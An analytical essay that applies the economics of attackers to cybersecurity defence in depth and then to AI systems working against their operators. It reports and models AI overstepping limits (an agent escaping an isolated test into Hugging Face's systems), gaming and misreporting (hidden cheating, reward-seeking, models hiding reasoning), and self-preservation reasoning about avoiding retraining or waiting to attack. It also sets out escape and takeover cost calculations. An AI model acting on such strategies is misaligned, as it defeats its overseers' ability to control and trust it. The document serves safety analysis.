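p × G > c + d × F

where p is the chance that the next attempt succeeds, G is what success is worth to him, c is the cost of the attempt, d is the chance that the defender detects it, and F is what detection costs him. F covers everything he would lose, which might be his freedom, his tools or the access he has gained so far. G doesn't have to be money. For an attacker who wants a document, it is the most he would give up to get it.

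Suppose the prize is worth $1 million and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, so that an attempt brings in $1,000 on average. An attempt isn't worth making if it costs $5,000, but it is at $5 unless the expected penalty is more than $995. With a 1% chance of detection, the penalty itself would have to be more than $99,500.

The expected penalty, d × F, comes from the economist Gary Becker, who applied it to crime in 1968. In this formula, doubling the chance of detection deters an attacker as much as doubling the punishment. Defenders who can't punish attackers can therefore still try to deter them by raising the chance of detection. North Korea, for example, is unlikely to hand its hackers over to the FBI, and when Binance's attackers were detected in June, they lost little more than their access to one laptop.

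If none of these numbers changes, the attacker following this rule makes the same decision after every failure. He doesn't attack if each attempt costs $5,000. If each costs $5, he keeps trying until he succeeds or the defender catches him, and without detection he would spend $5,000 on average to win $1 million.

An opportunistic attacker also has to add to c whatever he could have earned by attacking another firm. A persistent attacker doesn't, although he may have other uses for his time or computing power.

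Detection also limits the attacker if it ends the campaign. In the example, each attempt is ten times as likely to alert the defender as to succeed, so the attacker gets in before being detected only about 9% of the time. If he can start again after each detection, he has a 61% chance of getting in at least once in ten campaigns. The defender therefore needs to know whether an attacker can come back, as Binance's attacker did.

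### Many attempts against many layers

Most organisations put several obstacles in an attacker's way, such as passwords, firewalls, malware scanners and restricted permissions. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), asked how well this "defence in depth" would hold if AI could make huge numbers of original attempts. In the first model in Lohn (2026), *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, an attempt has to get past all n layers at once. If p is now the chance of getting past a single layer, the chance of at least one breach in N attempts is

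L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

The table applies this to layers that each stop 95% of attempts.

| Layers | Breach risk, 1,000 attempts | Breach risk, 100,000 attempts | Breach risk, 10 million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 4 | 0.6% | 46% | Almost 100% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 3% | 96% |
| 6 | 0.002% | 0.2% | 14% |

Each extra layer offsets a twentyfold increase in the number of attempts and also makes each attempt less worthwhile. With a prize of $1 million, an attempt is worth $125 on average against three layers but only 31 cents against five, so even an attempt that costs $5 would lose money on average against five layers.

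The layers don't have to be this strong. Lohn's own example uses ten layers that each fail 43% of the time, which keeps the risk of a breach from five attempts down to 0.1%. About 25 such layers would keep the risk that low against a million attempts.

In a second model, every layer eventually gives way, but each one delays the attacker while the defender looks for them. If both work at the same speed, the attacker gets past a layer unnoticed 37% of the time. Doubling both speeds leaves time for more attempts but doesn't change that figure. If only the attacker becomes twice as fast, the figure rises to 61%. Over 20 layers, that makes a given attempt about 22,000 times more likely to succeed.

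### Attackers who learn

In the first model, the attacker is unlikely to succeed because he has to beat every layer again on each attempt. With 15 layers and a 5% chance at each, he would need about 3 × 10¹⁹ attempts on average. If he could keep using whatever got him past each layer, he would need only 300.

Lohn's third model allows this kind of learning but adds detection. When defenders notice an attacker, they repair everything he has broken and he has to start again. In Lohn's example, 100,000 attackers, or one attacker who comes back 100,000 times, face 15 layers. Each attempt has a 5% chance of beating the current layer and a 5% chance of being detected. Lohn puts the chance of at least one breach at less than 5%.

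Lohn's estimate that each attacker has about one chance in 2.2 million of getting through unnoticed is much too low. An attacker fails 19 times on average before beating a layer, or 285 times for all 15, so Lohn raises the 95% chance that a failure goes unnoticed to the power of 285. But this is the chance for an attacker who fails an average number of times, and most of those who get through fail fewer times than that.

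Putting the average number of failures into the formula understates the risk that an attacker stays unnoticed. For example, if each failure has a 5% chance of being noticed, an attacker who fails once before beating a layer has a 95% chance of staying unnoticed, and one who fails 37 times has a 15% chance. Those chances average 55%. The two attackers fail 19 times on average, for which the formula gives 0.95¹⁹, or 38%. This is lower because 18 fewer failures than average raise the chance by more than 18 extra failures reduce it.

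The exact figure is easy to work out. On any attempt, the attacker beats the layer (5%), fails unnoticed (90.25%), or fails and alerts the defender (4.75%). An unnoticed failure leaves him where he was, so only the other two outcomes matter. His chance of beating the layer undetected is

p/(1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)) = 0.05/0.0975 ≈ 0.513

For 15 layers, this gives a chance of about 1 in 22,400, a hundred times better than Lohn's figure. With 100,000 attackers, the chance of at least one breach is about 99%. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes 22 layers.

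The calculation follows Lohn in assuming that only failed attempts can be detected. If successful attempts can also be detected, the breach risk with 15 layers is 87%, and 21 layers are enough.

| Defences against 100,000 attackers | Breach risk, Lohn's formula | Breach risk, exact |
|---|---|---|
| 15 layers, 5% success, 5% detection | 4% | 99% |
| 22 layers | 0.005% | 4% |
| 30 layers | Under 0.00001% | 0.02% |
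| 15 layers, detection raised to 10% | Under 0.00001% | 1.2% |
| 15 layers, success cut to 2.5% | Under 0.00001% | 0.9% |

Lohn's qualitative result, that a few more layers offset a great many more attackers, still holds. With 29 layers, the risk would stay below 5% against ten million attackers. However, the correction changes his advice on where to spend. Under his formula, doubling the number of layers, the detection rate or the difficulty of each layer reduces the risk by roughly similar amounts. Under the exact formula, doubling the number of layers is about 50 times as effective as doubling either the detection rate or the difficulty, although it may also cost much more.

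A campaign in this model lasts about 21 attempts on average. If each attempt costs $5 and there is no penalty, a breach would cost a persistent attacker an average of about $2.4 million against 15 layers and about $250 million against 22. Neither would be worth attempting to steal $1 million, but $250 million is small compared with what Binance lost.

Schneier is bleaker in *Phishing Has Gotten Very Good*, writing that against an adversary with enough skill, money and motivation, "no network is secure. Period." Lohn's formulas partly support this, because no finite number of layers brings the risk to zero. But an attacker who would need $250 million can run out of money before getting in, so a defender doesn't need a risk of exactly zero. In an op-ed that CSET summarises in *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025), Lohn sounded less hopeful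 and warned that defence in depth could break down against adaptive attackers working at large scale.

The odds depend heavily on what an attacker keeps after the defender finds him. Lohn assumes that the attacker keeps nothing, because the defender can see from its logs which defences he broke. Binance replaced a laptop and changed passwords, but it couldn't make the attackers forget who worked on the wallets. If each new campaign against 15 layers began with five of them already beaten, the average number of campaigns needed would fall from 22,400 to about 800. But Lohn also ignores a benefit to the defender, since a repair made after one attack keeps out anyone else who had found the same weakness.

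### Layers that fail together

These formulas multiply probabilities, which is correct only if one layer's failure doesn't make the others more likely to fail. The attackers reached the computers of Binance's two wallet engineers through the same AI tool, so the computers were not the separate obstacles they may have seemed.

Five independent layers that each stop 95% of attempts let through about one attempt in 3.2 million. But if one attempt in 10,000 finds an administrator's password that opens all five, the chance of a breach per attempt is more than 300 times higher, and a sixth layer that accepts the same password makes almost no difference. The defender then gains more from separating the layers so that no single password opens them all than from adding another layer.

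Lohn's attacker also has only one route in. In Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026), an attacker can choose among many routes but has to beat every layer on the chosen one, a structure the paper calls "OR-of-ANDs". If a firm puts 22 layers in front of its own staff and 15 in front of a supplier's connection, a persistent attacker will eventually find the supplier's connection. On the figures above, the firm's risk is then 99% rather than 4%.

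### Attempts that repeat one another

Attempts can also all fail for the same reason. Lohn points out that a defence that stops one copy of a worm will typically stop all the others, so a million identical attempts have roughly the same chance of success as one.

Attempts that look different may still fail for the same reason, so treating them as independent can overstate the attacker's odds. If each attempt has an independent one in 1,000 chance of success, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But if only one target in ten has a flaw the attacker can find, and each attempt on such a target has a one in 100 chance of finding it, the average chance per attempt is still one in 1,000, while 1,000 attempts on a randomly chosen target have only about a 10% chance of success. The attacker will almost certainly find the flaw if the target has one, but more attempts don't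 help against the other nine targets in ten.

Each failure makes it more likely that the attacker is facing one of the nine, which gives him a reason to stop. With a $1 million prize and no penalty, an attacker who pays $500 per attempt should give up after about 75 failures. If there were a flaw within his reach, he would have only a 53% chance of finding it by then. At $5 per attempt, he should continue for about 540 failures, which raises that chance to 99.6%, so when he gives up, there is almost certainly no flaw he could have found.

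Researchers can measure how varied an AI system's attempts are. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) did so in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. They gave six models up to 999 tries at each problem in five sets of tasks outside security. A second AI model ended a run if three answers in a row were essentially the same. When the models got no feedback, 92% to 100% of runs on four of the five sets ended this way, usually long before the computing budget ran out.

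Repeated tries raised the success rate by 6 to 17 percentage points over the first answer alone, depending on the tasks. Telling the model whether it was right helped most on a set of expert exam questions, where the gain was 25 points with feedback and 9 without. A hacker usually gets this feedback, since he can see whether he has broken in.

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten short ones that used the same total amount of computing. On real software problems, the long run solved 67%, while 70% were solved by at least one of the short runs. Ten independent runs, each with only a 20% chance of solving any given problem, would have solved 89%, so the short runs were probably failing on the same problems. Splitting the computing helped much more on expert exam questions, where it raised the success rate from 42% to 61%.

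The newest models gained the least from starting over, and some did better on advanced mathematics with one long run. That makes them more like Lohn's learning attacker than his independent one, although these results come from mathematics, medicine, software and general knowledge rather than hacking.

### How far extra computing goes

Researchers measure a model's success at hacking tasks against its budget of tokens, the small pieces of text it reads and writes. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models tested on such tasks were still improving at 50 million.

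That is steady progress, but slower than independent attempts would produce. In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If the 25-fold increase in tokens worked like 25 independent attempts at 5% each, the model would succeed 72% of the time. These curves also average over easy and hard tasks, so they don't give the odds against any one target.

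A larger token budget does let models complete longer attacks. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best models could complete tasks that take a skilled human about 2 hours 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens, and raising the budget to 50 million increased that length to about 14 hours. One simulated attack on a network would take an expert roughly 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI thinks the gains are largest where a model can check its own work, for instance by testing an exploit.

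Giving a single run more tokens eventually becomes wasteful. AISI found that as the token budget grew, the average number of tokens used per success first fell and then rose, because the extra tokens went to runs in which the model had already made a fatal mistake or got stuck. A persistent attacker may therefore do best to abandon a run after a while and start another against the same target.

On easier targets, an attacker may not need a second run. AISI later tested two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, on a set of narrow hacking problems. Both succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks, which would take a person up to 12 hours, with only 2.5 million tokens.

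The success rates don't account for detection, but a more capable attacker also fails less often, which gives defenders fewer chances to detect it. In the corrected version of Lohn's example, 22 layers hold off 100,000 attackers who each have a 5% chance of beating a layer per attempt. If that chance rose to 50% and defenders still detected 5% of failed attempts, a single attacker would get through all 22 layers undetected about a third of the time.

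## Which economic bounds apply to an AI system with its own aims

The attackers in Lohn's models start outside and have to work their way in, but an AI system that works against its operators, the people who train and run it, already has access. They may have given it the passwords, files and permission to run programs that it needs to do its job.

The economics of security suggests a reassuring argument about AI systems with their own aims. Ordinary computers are full of known flaws, yet most people come to little harm, because attackers have to choose victims, spend effort and get their money out. AI systems will also have flaws, in their goals as well as their code. If society can live with flawed computers, perhaps it can trust AI systems on similar terms.

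How far that argument applies depends on the attacker. In *Mickens on Security*, Schneier quotes the computer scientist James Mickens, who joked that "you're either dealing with Mossad or not-Mossad". A good password and some care with email will probably protect you from everyone except Mossad, Israel's intelligence service. The limits that protect a dentist with poor security are limits on thieves, and Herley claimed them only for attackers who want money.

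What would limit an AI system that worked against its operators is a separate question from whether any system does. A company with good reason to think its model harmless might still want to know what would limit the model if the company were wrong. A system has an aim, whether or not it has feelings, if it keeps acting in ways that bring about some result and finds other ways when those stop working.

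### What would still limit it

| Economic bound | For a thief | For an AI system working against its operators |
|---|---|---|
| Choice among targets | Easier victims draw him away | Mostly disappears |
| Monetisation | He needs buyers, mules or a ransom | Mostly disappears |
| Cost of effort | He pays in time and money | Weakens, but the computing budget remains |
| Finite gain | The victim has only so much money | Depends on the aim |
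| Expected penalty | Prison, lost tools | Remains if the aim extends beyond the current task |
| Opportunity cost | The next-best victim | Remains, mainly as a reason to wait |

An opportunistic thief leaves most firms alone because others are easier to attack. But if an AI system's aim requires it to avoid retraining, only an attack on the company that trains it would help. The system also doesn't need to work out which targets are worth attacking.

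Herley's argument that there are too few attackers to target everyone also fails. A company can run a copy of a model for each customer, so if the model has a hostile aim, every customer has a potential attacker inside its systems. The copies come from the same training, so probably either most of them share the aim or none do.

An AI system with its own aims would still have some choice of target. One that needed more computing power could take it from any badly defended firm, choosing among outsiders much as an ordinary criminal does. But it would also have to get past its own operators.

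An AI system that can achieve its aim through access alone doesn't need to turn that access into money. It can benefit from an altered test result or a cancelled retraining run without a money mule. Monetisation becomes a constraint again if the system has to pay for something outside the company. For example, if it copied itself to a server rented at $20 an hour, keeping the copy running would cost about $175,000 a year. The system would have to earn or steal that money and find a way to pay the bill.

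The computing power available to an AI system limits how much effort it can put into attacks, even when an attempt costs it no money. The system resembles the costless attacker of the traditional threat model in that respect, because its operators pay for the chips and the electricity.

Suppose operators allow 10 million tokens per task, an attempt to escape their control takes 1 million, and one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. A system that ignored its assigned work could make ten attempts per task and would succeed in about one task in 1,000, so a company that runs a million such tasks should expect about 1,000 successes. If the system did its job and put only 1% of its tokens into attempts, carrying unfinished attempts over from task to task, the company should still expect about ten. These figures assume that attempts are independent, so a system that kept repeating the same mistake would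 succeed much less often.

Operators set the limit on an AI system's computing themselves, which they can't do with a thief's budget. To judge the risk, they have to add up the computing available to all copies of the model. Capping the computing for each task does most to prevent long attacks, such as the simulated network attack in AISI's tests.

Finite gain, expected penalty and opportunity cost are easier to understand together. Let A be what the system gets, measured by its own aim, if it carries on working as its operators intend. Let G be what it gets if it acts against them and succeeds, and B what it gets if it tries and fails. With a chance p of success, acting against them is the better choice when

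p × G + (1 − p) × B > A

or

p > (A − B)/(G − B)

An attack is worthwhile to the system only if its probability of success exceeds what the system stands to lose by failing, divided by the difference in value between success and failure. This is the profit condition, p > C/V, with the system's own valuation of outcomes in place of money. If carrying on without attacking is worth 10 to the system, failure 0 and success 100, the attack needs a better than 10% chance of success.

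Finite gain protects operators well against a system with modest aims, but hardly at all against one whose aims have no natural stopping point. If a system wants a high score on its current task, and honest work would earn 90 out of a possible 100, breaking the rules is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 90%. A system that valued each extra computer as much as the last might value success at a million and ordinary service at 10, so it would break the rules at any chance of success better than one in 100,000.

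An AI system can't be sent to prison, but its operators can retrain it, delete it or take away its access. These penalties can deter it only if its aim extends beyond the current task. A system that aims only for a high score on that task loses nothing if a new model replaces it afterward. Even a system with a longer-term aim has little to lose if its operators already plan to retire it next month.

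Having many copies can work against the system, because operators who catch one copy can withdraw all of them, whereas catching one burglar doesn't stop the others. Suppose a million copies each took an action with a one in 100,000 chance of detection. The chance that every copy escaped notice would be about one in 22,000. A cautious system would therefore have to act through only a few copies and give up most of the advantage of numbers. This assumes that the operators recognise what they have found, but they may mistake a single odd incident for an ordinary bug.

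### When penalties teach concealment

Penalties can fail in another way. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) models an AI system that can do a task honestly, cheat openly, or cheat and hide it. Suppose a finished task earns 100 points. Honest work takes effort worth 50 points, cheating takes 5, and hiding the cheating takes another 10. Inspectors catch 90% of open cheating but only 20% of hidden cheating.

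| Strategy | Average return with no penalty | Average return if detected cheating earns nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 50 | 50 |
| Open cheating | 95 | 5 |
| Hidden cheating | 85 | 65 |

The penalty makes hidden cheating the best strategy. If the system switches from open to hidden cheating, inspectors find it in 20% of tasks instead of 90%, so cheating appears to have fallen even though the system still cheats on every task. If honest work used up only 30 points, the system would be left with 70 and the penalty would succeed.

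Hochberg instead proposes removing the rewards for cheating. Honest work is then the best choice on any task the system can do, however poor the inspectors are. Removing these rewards is difficult because developers must first know which shortcuts their scoring rewards.

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) reaches a similar result for training that rewards a system for completing its mission and penalises the violations a monitor detects. If breaking a safety rule earns more reward on average, even after penalties, training can favour systems that treat the rule as an obstacle. More training can also make a system better at evading the monitor, which lowers the expected penalty even if the punishment stays the same.

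### Waiting for better odds

A thief's opportunity cost is the gain forgone from the next-best victim, while an AI system's is the benefits of ordinary service and may also include the chance to attack later.

Suppose a system has a 5% chance of success now and would have a 30% chance in a year, once its operators have given it more access. If there is an 80% chance that it will still be in use by then, waiting gives it a 24% chance overall. It should therefore behave well for a year, and the operators would learn little about its aims from its good behaviour.

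If the AI system had only a 10% chance of still being in use later, waiting would give it a 3% chance of success, and it would do better to act at once. Replacing models quickly could therefore provoke early attempts. But an early attempt would have a poor chance of success, so it may be better for the operators than a later one with a good chance.

### Giving an AI system something to lose

If a system is dangerous because it has little to lose, people could give it more to lose. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), by the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, argues for this. It starts from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to mutual attack. People who find that a capable AI system has aims unlike theirs will want to switch it off or retrain it. That gives the system a reason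 to strike first, which gives people a stronger reason to do the same.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving such systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which let strangers do business with each other. A system could then work for pay and spend the money on its own aims, and attacking people would end that income. They doubt that protecting AI systems from mistreatment would be enough, because such protection doesn't give each side a continuing reason to want the other around.

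Trade raises A in the formula. Suppose a system values success at 100 and failure at 0, and trade is worth 5 a year to it. If the arrangement has a 90% chance of continuing from each year to the next, it is worth 50 in total, and the system should attack only if its chance of success is above 50%. If the arrangement has only a 50% chance of continuing each year, it is worth 10 in total, and the system should attack if its chance of success is above 10%.

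Developers replace their models often, so the second case may be closer to current practice. A system also has little reason to rely on a promise that its developer can break without penalty, so it matters to Salib and Goldstein that courts would enforce the contracts.

Letting an AI system own property also carries a risk, because the system can use its money to rent computers and pay people. Suppose trade raises the chance of success it would need before attacking from 10% to 50%, but its wealth raises its actual chance from 5% to 60%. In that case, giving it property rights to discourage an attack would lead it to attack.

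The proposal also offers little protection against a system whose aims can never be fully satisfied. A system that values success at a million and the arrangement at 50 would give up the arrangement for any chance of success better than one in 20,000. A system that aims only at today's score has no use for savings. The argument works best for a system with long-term but fairly modest aims, and nobody knows how likely training is to produce one.

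### Is a trained model an attacker?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has long argued that AI developers should think like security professionals. His fictional dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (MIRI, 2017) explains why. One character describes a program that accepts a kilobyte of input, which allows about 10^2,400 possible inputs, and 10^100 of them make it misbehave. Trying a billion random inputs a second wouldn't find one of these before the end of the universe, but someone who understands the program might.

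The character adds that "what matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part". A process that searches hard for a particular result can find rare failures even if nobody intends harm. Training is such a process, since it searches for behaviour that scores well.

Yudkowsky distinguishes blocking the attacks one can think of from removing the assumptions on which safety depends. A programmer who hides the password file assumes that nobody will find it. A better programmer stores only scrambled passwords that can't be unscrambled, so reading the file doesn't help an attacker much. By this standard, it is uncomfortable to rely on an AI system not finding an attack worthwhile. Yudkowsky thinks that if a system would hurt its developers whenever it became capable enough, they should build a different one.

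His sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, considers systems so new that their builders have to invent their own best practices. That is another difference from ordinary security, where firms can learn from decades of crime which flaws attackers usually ignore.

The alignment researcher Quintin Pope replied in 2023 that training a model to have good values is mostly not a security problem. A filter that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it. But if a training method gives a model good values 99% of the time, the training algorithm doesn't search for ways to defeat it. He noted that chatbots don't try to trick themselves into breaking their rules, though users do.

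Pope accepted that a bad enough failure would create a real adversary, but he argued that this possible future system can't interfere with the training that comes before it. He and Yudkowsky both want developers to avoid creating hostile systems, but they disagree about how hard that is.

A 99% success rate is less reassuring when many companies train models. If each of 20 models had an independent 1% chance of turning out hostile, the chance of at least one hostile model would be 18%. Baum's argument also challenges Pope's distinction. The training algorithm may not adapt to defeat a monitor, but the model can if evading the monitor earns it more reward. Anything developers use to score the model is then subject to something like an unplanned attack.

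In *AI is easy to control*, also from 2023, Nora Belrose and Pope also argued that developers can inspect and change every number inside a model, which no employer can do with a person's brain. They argued that a secret plot would use parts of the network that could otherwise improve the model's score, so training should tend to remove it. This is plausible if the plot serves no purpose during training, but less convincing if the hidden aim gives the model a reason to score well.

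In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, and reject the view that it is like a separate species. They call it a tool that people can and should keep under control, and expect organisations to give a system power over important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. According to the Berkman Klein Center's notice for a talk by Narayanan, also titled *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), he expects even transformative effects to arrive slowly, and distinguishes progress in AI methods from their application and adoption.

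Slow adoption would keep a hostile system's chance of success low for longer and give people time to discover careless or incompetent systems. A system that behaves reliably because its chance of success is still low passes every early test, so slow adoption works less well against it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's policy advice follows from their doubts about the threat. As oliviahelens summarises it in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, governments should build resilience and avoid drastic measures that would make things worse if AI turned out to be normal. In *unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue for disaster from vague theory and parables instead of evidence.

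### What training has produced so far

More evidence has since appeared, much of it about reinforcement learning (RL), which scores a model's outputs and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model trained this way might learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it believes the grader (the process that gives the score) will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking. The two tendencies look the same whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

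To separate them, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a capabilities training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and a second copy on documents in which these preferences were reversed. Both copies then received a task they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest with a supervisor.

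| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version had broken the promise about as often before it saw any of the documents, so the larger change was the fall to 9%. It could be honest, but its honesty depended heavily on what it thought would earn reward.

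This is good evidence that the late version put the grader ahead of its developers on this task, but weaker evidence of a hostile aim. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that treats reward as an end in itself from one that seeks reward to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding modification. Their results fit both kinds, but the economic bounds on each differ greatly. A model of the first kind gains little from overthrowing a company that already gives it high scores, while one of the second kind has a reason to behave well only while its operators can still change it.

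The result may also not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, whose developers publish versions from before and after this kind of training, and didn't find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too different from o3's, or the tendency may be less general than the original result suggests.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make some traits more common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to study when training should favour reward-seeking, and its hypothesis is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. If a model trains on 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind earns reward only there, while the habit of working out what the grader will reward can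 earn reward on all 100.

In the toy model, enough variety in training makes reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare. Developers use varied training to make models more capable, so if the hypothesis is right, they may be encouraging reward-seeking without meaning to. But explaining why a trait becomes more common doesn't show whether a model will acquire long-term aims of its own.

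Training can also teach a system to break rules when it benefits from doing so. In one experiment in *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), training increased both the genuine work a model did and its use of resources that were off limits. In another, the score the model reported approached the maximum while its actual progress on repairs declined.

However, some rule-breaking is easy to stop. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave seven models coding work in which a test contradicted the written specification. Two Claude models followed the specification without help. The other five cheated to satisfy the test in 88% of episodes. When the researchers added one sentence that made the priority clear, none of the seven cheated in 280 episodes, and they reported the conflict in 279.

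A system with a fixed hostile aim wouldn't normally give it up because of one sentence. These models seem to have misjudged, or conveniently reinterpreted, which instruction took priority. The experiment can't rule out a hostile system, since one might also obey when doing so did little to hinder its aim, but confusion about priorities is the simpler explanation.

Developers may be able to train better aims directly. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated an OpenAI experiment that rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. One small open model improved on tests that differed from its training, as OpenAI's model had. The effect was much weaker on other models, possibly because the training data weren't good enough or the newer models had less room to improve.

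Even worried researchers don't think today's models are mostly hostile. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) judged most current models to be pretty well aligned but worried about later ones. Whether future models will have bad aims by default is one of the central questions in Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026).

The latest reports about unreleased models are more alarming. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources who described internal models as difficult or even impossible to contain or control in tests. Some sources had seen models hide their reasoning or invent a cover story for it. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic pointed out that keeping a model inside the company doesn't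 make it safe.

These are anonymous accounts of unpublished tests, so outsiders can't check how often the failures happened or what caused them. A model can also be hard to contain without having any lasting aim against its operators, if it is very good at completing a task that the containment obstructs.

That seems to be what happened in July 2026, when an AI agent run by OpenAI left a supposedly isolated test of its hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence* that the models were taking part in an evaluation and hadn't developed a political agenda. OpenAI had relaxed some of the models' usual restrictions to see what they could do. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions.

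*Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices* (Sam, 2026) contrasts people who blame the incident on careless network security at the AI companies with people who fear that the models are slipping out of control. Better isolation might have stopped this agent, and it wouldn't have needed stopping if it had been more cautious, so both groups could be partly right.

The agent didn't need to sell anything it took, and its operators paid for its computing. It escaped two of the main limits on a human thief just by pursuing an assigned task without enough regard for the rules.
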